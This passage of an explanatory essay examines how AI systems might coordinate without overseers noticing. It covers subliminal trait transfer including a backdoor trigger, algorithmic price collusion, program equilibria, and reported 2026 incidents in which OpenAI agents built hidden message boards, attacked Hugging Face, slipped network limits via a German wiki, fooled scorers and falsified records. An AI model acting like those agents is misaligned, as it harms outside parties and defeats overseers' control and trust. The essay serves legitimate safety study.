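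The test most relevant to shared signals involved a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The student trained on number lists that contained no names or French, yet it answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none of the prompts with a man's name or no name. It also responded to women's names that were not in the teacher's training data.

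In the language experiments described earlier, newcomers had to take part in conversations to learn what a signal meant. Here, a model picked up a link between a signal and a response from training data that showed neither. A successor could inherit a convention this way without interacting with the models that used it, although the inherited link was unreliable.

Dubiński and colleagues also studied cheating in a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with it. They steered a teacher until it tried to cheat in every game, then had it produce number lists. Students trained on those lists, using the teacher's probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The original model did so in 10.9%, and students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers in at most 7.3%. A company training a successor has its own models' probabilities, so it could reproduce these conditions by accident.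 Training on text collected from the web would be much less likely to reproduce them.

### Is it a leak or a message?

A trait can pass to a student by accident, because the teacher's outputs happen to contain traces of it. I. J. Good's machines, by contrast, would design their successors on purpose, and a model that deliberately shaped its outputs to influence a successor would be sending a message. The owl experiments can be explained without a deliberate message. Researchers put the trait into the teacher, and the request for more numbers didn't mention a student. Some system prompts told the teacher to "imbue" its answers with its love for the animal, which might look like an invitation to send a message, but several results fit accidental transfer better.

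Amjith and colleagues trained student models on numbers from teacher models that hated cats. The students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers. If the numbers had carried a message about hating cats, they should not have made the students love cats. The pattern did not hold for crimson, which students of crimson-loving teachers named as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of crimson-hating teachers.

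The trait a student acquires often differs from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how data from a teacher with one preference changed a student's preferences for 29 alternatives. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, at least one alternative gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Blank and colleagues found that students even learned steering vectors made of random numbers, which had no meaning to communicate.

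An experiment could test directly whether a model is deliberately sending a message to its successor. Researchers would ask a model with a trait for two sets of number lists, telling it that one set will train its successor and the other will train an unrelated model. They would then train two identical students, one on each set. An unintended leak should transfer the trait about equally in both cases, while a model trying to influence its successor should transfer it more strongly through the lists it was told would train that successor. The two prompts would have to be nearly identical, because changing any part of a prompt can change the numbers slightly.

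A difference in transfer would be more convincing if it appeared only for traits that the model otherwise acts to preserve. Researchers could also look for a representation of the successor in the model's internal state and remove it while the model writes. If the extra transfer then disappeared, that would be good evidence that the model was writing for its successor.

To send such a message, the teacher would have to predict how its outputs would change another model's weights, and it would need some reason to favour its successor. But the successor would not need a reason to cooperate or any awareness of the message, because the developer's training procedure would change its weights.

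### Finding a trait in the weights

A trait passed through training data changes the student's weights, whether or not the teacher meant to pass it on, and an overseer can examine that change. Amjith and colleagues developed a method called a weight lens, which subtracts the original model's weights from the student's and calculates which words the difference makes more likely. For a student of a cat-loving teacher, those words point to cats. The method identified the trait of nearly every student they tested, without access to the training data. Hu and colleagues instead recovered a teacher's trait from the data it had produced.

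The weight lens worked on traits that a single word can name, such as an animal, a colour or a pattern, but no single word names a tendency to approve a colleague's faulty code under certain conditions. Amjith and colleagues also trained their student models on data from only one teacher, using a LoRA addition that kept the new training separate from all earlier training. A commercial model changes for many reasons at once during fine-tuning, and a model trained from scratch has no earlier weights to subtract.

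## Can systems coordinate without sending any message?

Coordination without messages, known as tacit coordination, may leave overseers with only the systems' actions to examine, whereas a trait passed on through training data also leaves the data. Reading everything the systems send each other might not reveal the arrangement.

Systems can coordinate without sending messages by reacting to what the others did, or by predicting what they will do. Most of the evidence on reactions comes from economics, because rival firms can keep prices high without talking to each other.

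### How retaliation can sustain cooperation

Suppose two agents review each other's code every day. Each can be lenient and let the other's faults through, or be strict and report them. The developer rewards an agent when its own work passes and when it finds faults in the other's work. Each agent's own payoff is:

| | The other is lenient | The other is strict |
|---|---|---|
| It is lenient | 3 | 0 |
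| It is strict | 5 | 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with leniency as cooperating and strictness as betraying the other agent. The developer wants both agents to be strict. If they meet only once, each does better by being strict, whatever the other does. Both then get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been lenient.

Repeated meetings change this, because an agent can make its leniency conditional. In the simplest version, called a grim trigger, each agent is lenient until the other is strict once, and is strict forever after. Let d be the discount factor, the measure of patience in Thompson's model, so that a payoff tomorrow is worth d times the same payoff today. An agent can then expect:

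- From staying lenient: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).
- From cheating today: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperation continues if the total from staying lenient is at least as large as the total from cheating. Multiplying both totals by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2. When d is 0.9, staying lenient yields 30 and cheating yields 14. When d is 0.4, staying lenient yields 5 and cheating yields about 5.7.

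The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the agents will meet again. If they know which meeting is the last, they have no reason to be lenient in it. That removes the reason to be lenient in the meeting before, and so on back to the first. The threat weakens if cheating takes longer to notice. An agent that can cheat for two days before the other reacts collects 5 on both days, so cooperation requires d² ≥ 1/2, or d of at least about 0.71.

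Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two agents that are strict every day also have no reason to change. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory identifies which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one a particular learning process will reach. Researchers have to run the systems to find out.

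### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Two firms selling similar products face a similar dilemma. They both earn more if they both charge high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market.

The programs used Q-learning. Each kept a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge in every situation. After each period, it adjusted the entry it had just used towards the profit it had earned plus the discounted value of the best choice in the new situation. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picked one at random, which it did less often over time.

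Each program could choose from 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each possible price in each of 225 situations. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs started with no information about the market, weren't instructed to cooperate, and couldn't exchange messages.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero is the competitive outcome, in which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. One is the profit the firms would make if a monopolist owned both. The programs averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings, and 0.85 in the main experiment. The figure was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

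To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off.

The programs learned to punish temporarily. They never learned a grim trigger, a strategy of permanent retaliation. Because they sometimes chose prices at random, permanent retaliation would have trapped them in a price war after the first mistake. Temporary punishment makes cooperation more robust when mistakes are common.

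This learning is slow. At mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or more than a year and a half even if they changed prices every minute. Prices started rising much earlier, but a firm would still have to accept a long period of poor decisions.

### Language models need much less time

Language models already have general knowledge of business, so they can skip most of this learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales from the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was also an AI system.

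The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and its agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist. The other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices than the first. A reader comparing the two texts would not see the first as an invitation to collude.

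In February 2026, the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive price of 1.47 but below the monopoly price of 1.92. Its profits were about 0.43 on Calvano and colleagues' scale, lower than GPT-4's.

Sellers can coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market among themselves.

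### When the arrangement breaks down

Most of these experiments pair identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents one feature at a time, using models based on DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in the agents' instructions.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
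| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion weights) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
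| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Much of this fits Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion harder, but a difference in ability didn't prevent it. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so a developer can't assume that pairing a strong model with a weaker reviewer will keep them from coordinating.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make agents less patient by telling them that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Average prices fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. This doesn't contradict Keppo and colleagues, because an agent can prefer earlier profit and still have a discount factor far above the threshold.

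Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning methods, in all 28 possible pairings, in a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices had settled at the competitive level in 25 of the 28. Q-learning wasn't one of the seven, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result. It does show that learning alone isn't enough to lead programs to high prices. Bichler and colleagues also cite later work in which the Q-learning result depended on how much the programs explored and how similar they were.

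For language models, the outcome depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. Agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every period kept prices high even here. Other agents read a summary of their own profits and set the odds of charging various prices for the next 25 periods. When these agents faced each other, they moved towards competitive prices. An overseer who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss how the connection to the market affects prices.

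### Strategy or poor learning?

Sellers may charge high prices because they have failed to learn that a lower price would earn them more, not because they have learned to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues raise this objection to a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted production even more than the others did. The threat of retaliation can't explain this, because programs without memory can't respond to what a rival did earlier.

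Calvano and colleagues' own programs did much better on this test. Without memory, the programs earned close to competitive profits. A grim trigger stops working in that market when the discount factor falls below about 0.40, and at 0.35 the profit score fell to 0.16. The score rose slightly at still lower values. The theory doesn't predict this rise, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on learning.

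Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that both explanations can be right under different conditions. They simulated Q-learning traders that had access to an asset's true value. Heavy trading moves the price and reveals that value, so the traders earn more as a group if each trades cautiously.

When others did little random trading, the traders could tell from the market price whether someone had traded aggressively. They learned to punish this by trading aggressively themselves for a period or two. Their profit score was about 0.75, which in this market meant profits about 10% above the competitive level. When the researchers hid the previous price from the traders, the score dropped to zero.

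When there was a lot of random trading, the programs still made extra profits, but for a different reason. Aggressive trades have the most variable results. After an unlucky loss, a program gave aggressive trading a low value and rarely tried it again, so its estimate stayed too low. A lucky gain had no such lasting effect, because the program kept making that trade and soon corrected its estimate. All the programs became too cautious, and each benefited from the others' caution. When the researchers forced one to trade aggressively, it made more money and the others didn't react. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

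This second case can hardly be called coordination, because no trader's caution depends on what the others do, but other investors still lose out. The distinction matters because a better trader could enter the market and exploit the timid ones, whereas traders that punish aggression would retaliate.

For language models, the evidence points towards strategy but is less direct. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, short-sighted agents priced competitively, as expected if concern about the future was keeping prices up. Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup when the sentence was about avoiding a price war, and fell by about as much when it was about undercutting.

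The evidence of actual punishment is weaker. When a competitor cut its price by one unit, a GPT-4 agent's next price was lower by about 0.10 units with the first set of instructions and 0.02 with the second. These are correlations from ordinary play, and they are much smaller than the response to Calvano and colleagues' forced price cuts. The agents also rarely mentioned price wars in their plans, doing so in only 239 of 88,419 sentences.

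### Why competition law fits badly

Competition authorities mostly look for an agreement. According to Dou and colleagues, they focus on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent because people usually need to communicate to keep collusion going. The programs in these experiments neither communicated nor left evidence of shared intent, so an investigator could obtain every record of contact between two firms and find nothing unlawful.

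The firms themselves might not know that their systems are coordinating. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead a seller to collude, and it said no. Two merchants could each get that answer, use the same model in good faith and end up overcharging their customers. Treating every high price as an offence isn't an easy solution, because sellers also raise prices for lawful reasons, such as a shortage.

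The law has some power over coordination without messages. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Authorities can also restrict the information that makes retaliation possible. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the department's case against RealPage over information-sharing between competitors.

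A developer who forbids AI agents from discussing how to review each other's work has the same problem as an authority looking for an agreement. The reviewers in the opening example can coordinate without discussion, because they only need to see whether their own work passed and remember the result the next day.

### Two copies that face the same choice

Retaliation requires a shared history, so a developer could weaken it by erasing the agents' memories after each task. Copies of one model might still coordinate the first time they meet, because each can use its own choice to predict the other's.

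Suppose the two reviewers are exact copies, receive the same input and make no random choices. They must then make the same choice, so the outcomes with payoffs of 5 and 0 can't occur. Both get 3 if they are lenient and 1 if they are strict. An agent that realises this seems to have a good reason to be lenient, even in a single meeting with no threat of punishment.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. David Lewis, who devised the signalling game described earlier, thought it was not, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and each copy does better by being strict whatever the other does. Others think an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. A trained model could act on either view, so the practical question for an overseer is how the model actually reasons.

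The argument from evidence can work even if the copies are imperfect. Let p be the chance that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Being lenient is worth 3p, and being strict is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Leniency is at least as good if p is at least 5/7, or about 71%.

Researchers apparently haven't measured p directly for copies of a language model, and the nearest evidence on how alike they choose is mixed. Copies of GPT-4o often understood each other's invented vocabularies without having seen them, and GPT-6 Astra split Chen's points almost evenly in nearly every reply. But Fish and colleagues note that identical agents typically behave differently from each other and between runs, partly because language models generate text with some randomness. Calvano and colleagues' programs started out identical but settled on the same constant price in only 28%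 of sessions.

Even a high rate of agreement between copies wouldn't show that they can coordinate. If a model is lenient 99% of the time for unrelated reasons, two copies will nearly always match, but a copy that decides to be strict could infer almost nothing about what the other will do. A better test would be to find a change in the input that makes one copy switch, then check whether another copy given the same input also switches. The test should also vary the copies' instructions and past work, since agents on a real team rarely see identical text.

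### Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligences relies on one system being able to predict another with confidence. Computer scientists have worked out some cases in which it can. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before choosing, and neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites earlier related work by R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

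The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise. With the payoffs above, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then cheats. The two programs therefore cooperate even though they meet only once and exchange no messages.

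The arrangement is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls this program IsMeBot, and notes that the original would cheat against a copy with even an added comment, although the comment doesn't change what the program does.

Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of code with a mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and cheats otherwise. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they cooperate anyway:

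1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the proof system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system that can prove this statement can also prove P itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

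FairBot doesn't need the other program's code to match its own, so an added comment doesn't prevent cooperation. A program that always cheats can't exploit FairBot either, because FairBot will never find a proof that such a program cooperates, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. The original version could search for proofs without limit, and the 2016 paper extends the result to programs with limited resources.

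A program can also run its opponent instead of proving anything about it. In *Robust Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described a program that runs the other program and copies its choice. Each program has a small chance of cooperating without running the other, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, and each earlier program in the chain then copies the choice to cooperate.

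### Do neural networks meet the assumptions?

These results assume that each program can read the other's code, be sure that this code is what will run, and work out what it will do. Language models don't obviously meet any of these conditions. Rival companies keep their models' weights secret, and agents on the same team can't normally inspect each other's weights either. Even with access to the weights, nobody knows how to prove that a model with billions of them will be lenient in a particular situation.

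It is also unclear what should count as the program. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, its instructions and everything it has read during the task. If all of this counts, two agents with the same weights but different tasks are different programs, and IsMeBot would cheat. If only the weights count, an agent might cooperate with a copy whose instructions tell it to report any fault it finds. The agents would also have to follow the rule reliably, which the programs in the proofs do by definition.

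Simulation is the most realistic of these methods for AI systems that help build their successors, because developers may let them run models as part of their work. An agent could describe a planned review to a copy of the reviewer and see how it responds. The response would be good evidence only if the copy received nearly the same input as the real reviewer. The agent would also have to write that input down, and overseers could then read it.

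## Has coordination between AI agents gone unobserved in practice?

Coordination between AI agents has gone unobserved, at least for long enough to do damage. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged unauthorised messages, mostly in readable English, on one of the company's own servers and on public websites. Some employees saw signs of this in May and June, but OpenAI didn't shut the agents down until some of them had broken into another company's systems.

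### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone, without internet access. But they all installed software from the same internal server, and some found a way to leave messages for each other there.

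In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research reconstructed what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

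About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

In some ExploitGym tasks, the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. An agent with an impossible task posted the first message on the board, asking others for ideas. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved, though these made up 22% of all tasks (198 of 898).

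The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine how they obtained the flag. Most of their later projects were attempts to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

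### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger reasoning budget, which became the main coordinator of the cheating projects. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents directed the attack on Hugging Face.

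The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. When one file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules didn't always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents also sometimes ignored requests to hold off and overwrote each other's work.

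The spread of personal mailboxes shows a convention forming, much as in Lewis's signalling game. On 9 July, an agent announced a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told its peers. A few minutes later it tried to use its partner's mailbox, but the partner didn't have one. The partner began using the first agent's mailbox after another five hours. A few hours after that, an agent copied the idea from a third agent's mailbox, calling it a "new convention". Wijk and colleagues counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes.

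Some projects required agents to risk failing their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and asked them to run experiments that might end their runs. One agent agreed, then tried to postpone. Another told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget but that "fairness says go", and it apparently went ahead.

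Such sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, and one called its sacrifice "rational" for that reason. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment dropped its own version shortly before submitting its task, because the risk to its score was too high.

Even so, a habit learned in training is a better explanation for why an agent would help others just before its run ends. The threat of retaliation can't explain this, because nobody can reward or punish the agent afterwards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the unauthorised communication to training in which agents worked together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool found other ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases, such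 as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

### Why they joined the attack, and which agents refused

Wijk and colleagues used an AI tool to classify the reasons, often more than one each, given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Getting information about the scorer was a reason for 97 agents, getting solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks for 89, and helping their peers or the group for 21. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main reason for about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but the agents' own statements and projects support them.

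The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that its user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another acknowledged the same limit but continued, citing the impossible task and "peers doing it". A third stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. When another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the third agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

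A few agents refused. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't". Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the others to consent or veto. One vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed it complied. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined the attack.

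None of the dissenting agents told a person. They either left or complained to other agents. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a person. Some of these thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it but didn't look for one. Drexler's proposal to use AI systems as checks on each other depends on dissenters reporting to people.

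Agents also falsified small parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer. The investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler cases.

### The German wiki

A second case became public on 4 September. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) described about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 different names the agents gave themselves, though one agent could have used several.

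The agents were answering timed questions by looking things up on the web. They usually had plenty of time for the first of five questions and then a long break. After that, they had as little as 65 seconds to answer each remaining question. An agent that could look up another agent's answers therefore had a large advantage. OpenAI had allowed these agents to read the internet but not to write on it, and the agents found a way around the restriction.

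Von Arx and colleagues reconstructed the main events from the wiki's edit history and visitor records:

- **11 May:** An agent tried to edit a different public wiki.
- **24 May:** Agents first succeeded in posting on DSEwiki. They began with lists of links that were useful for their tasks.
- **16 June:** Activity rose sharply, and the agents began addressing each other directly and sharing answers.
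- **19 June:** An agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages and made a backup that would last longer.
- **20 June:** An agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked.
- **21 June:** Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared.
- **22 June:** The agents abruptly stopped posting, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

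From this, Von Arx and colleagues inferred that the agents belonged to OpenAI, that they had used the wiki to cheat, and that OpenAI had probably discovered and stopped them. They think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. Some deleted pages can't be recovered.

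OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. The evidence that it intervened in June is circumstantial, because the task could have ended by chance the day after the first visits. But the visits continued, and 33 OpenAI-linked addresses appeared on 26 June alone, so several people at the company seem to have known about the wiki by then. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) quotes two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which suggests July or August. The two accounts could both be true if the employees who visited the wiki in June didn't tell those officials.

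When Reuters first asked, OpenAI said it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen. The next day, it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI said it had treated the wiki case as an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, but had handled the Hugging Face case as a security breach.

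Fortune (2026) later reported that the researchers had found agent activity both before and after the period in their first report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki. Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and nobody has yet traced the posts on most of the new sites to a particular company.

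### Who noticed what, and when

The two cases overlapped, and people came across parts of them several times before either became public.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board on the internal server, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July server incident still didn't grasp the board's existence or significance |
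| By 19 June | DSEwiki's administrator found unwanted pages and began deleting them | Agents made backups |
| 21 June | Someone using an OpenAI-linked address visited DSEwiki | The agents stopped posting the next day |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
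| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out | It disclosed a breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July |
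| Late August | Von Arx's group found the DSEwiki posts | It published them on 4 September |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

The June alert is the clearest missed opportunity. The responders had connected the suspicious activity to a group of agents sending each other messages, so they had found the channel. OpenAI says the significance of the communication was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter public summary says they "should have".

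On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents found another way to leave messages and set up a new board to replace the erased one. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board, so the model may already have learned to look for such channels. An overseer who closes a channel without retraining the model may then have to find the next one.

Information also passed between different models. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain control there. The earlier agents may not have intended to help a different model. This route is much simpler than subliminal learning, because the later agents only had to read what the earlier ones had left.

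### Were the messages hidden?

These channels were mostly unwatched. Apart from files, the main board contained about 63,000 messages, largely made up of English words and abbreviations run together in capitals. An engineer could have recognised requests for help, assignments and reports of results. But Wijk and colleagues found many messages hard to interpret without their context, much as outsiders struggle with the jargon of Emergence's simulated towns. The files took up most of the raw data, but the agents used common formats, and the investigators decoded about 4,500 of the 5,855 files they identified. Near the end, some agents began signing their messages to prove who had sent them and prevent impersonation, but the text remained readable.

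The agents were just as open in their written reasoning, where they often said what they were doing and noted that it was unauthorised. OpenAI had software that monitors such reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring of these specific behaviours with hindsight.

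The agents rarely seemed interested in hiding from people. They frequently tried to get past automated security checks that blocked them, and some gave misleading descriptions of changes they made on Hugging Face's systems. But the investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving the people at OpenAI. Seetharaman and Satter report that agents on the wiki discussed ways to evade detection, but in posts that anyone could read.

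So neither case shows that agents can hide a message from a person who reads it carefully. The search methods also favoured readable messages. Wijk and colleagues obtained most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main board. They also found other kinds of communication in those transcripts, but that search would have missed an agent that coordinated only through ordinary-looking behaviour. Von Arx's group and the volunteers likewise found posts that were recognisable as messages.

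### How reliable is the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company to cover only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier message boards during training and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the activity, so they couldn't test how it would behave in different circumstances.

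OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals they disclose in the report.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had. They were relying on one AI system to check others,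 including copies of itself, and collusion between those systems would undermine the check.

The evidence is stronger on the scale of the events than on the agents' motives. The transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied many more. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators' tools traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and most of the rest to a likely author. A mistake by the analysis agents could change how many agents seemed to act out of loyalty to their peers, but it would hardly affect the finding that hundreds of agents worked together.

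Wijk and colleagues also write that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, they write, but they stand by their conclusions.

Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted colleagues' efforts to examine a wider pattern of agent activity. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. A review of all unauthorised communication since May could have revealed the wiki case earlier.

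Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, drew a more alarming conclusion than the joint report did. She felt the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which she imagined starting with agents gaining control of an AI company. She expected that within about six months, leading agents would be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside such a company, but she didn't predict a takeover that soon.

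Her forecast depends on whether the trend continues and whether agents acquire goals that persist after a test ends. The July agents were trying to get a passing score, and most of the activity subsided when many of their runs ended on 12 July. But Cotra points out that they probably could have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. Their failure to hide is therefore only weak evidence that later agents would be easy to catch.

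### Cases at other companies

Coordination of this kind has also occurred outside OpenAI. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson also lists a hacking group that divided an attack among several agents to get past safeguards, but people planned that cooperation.

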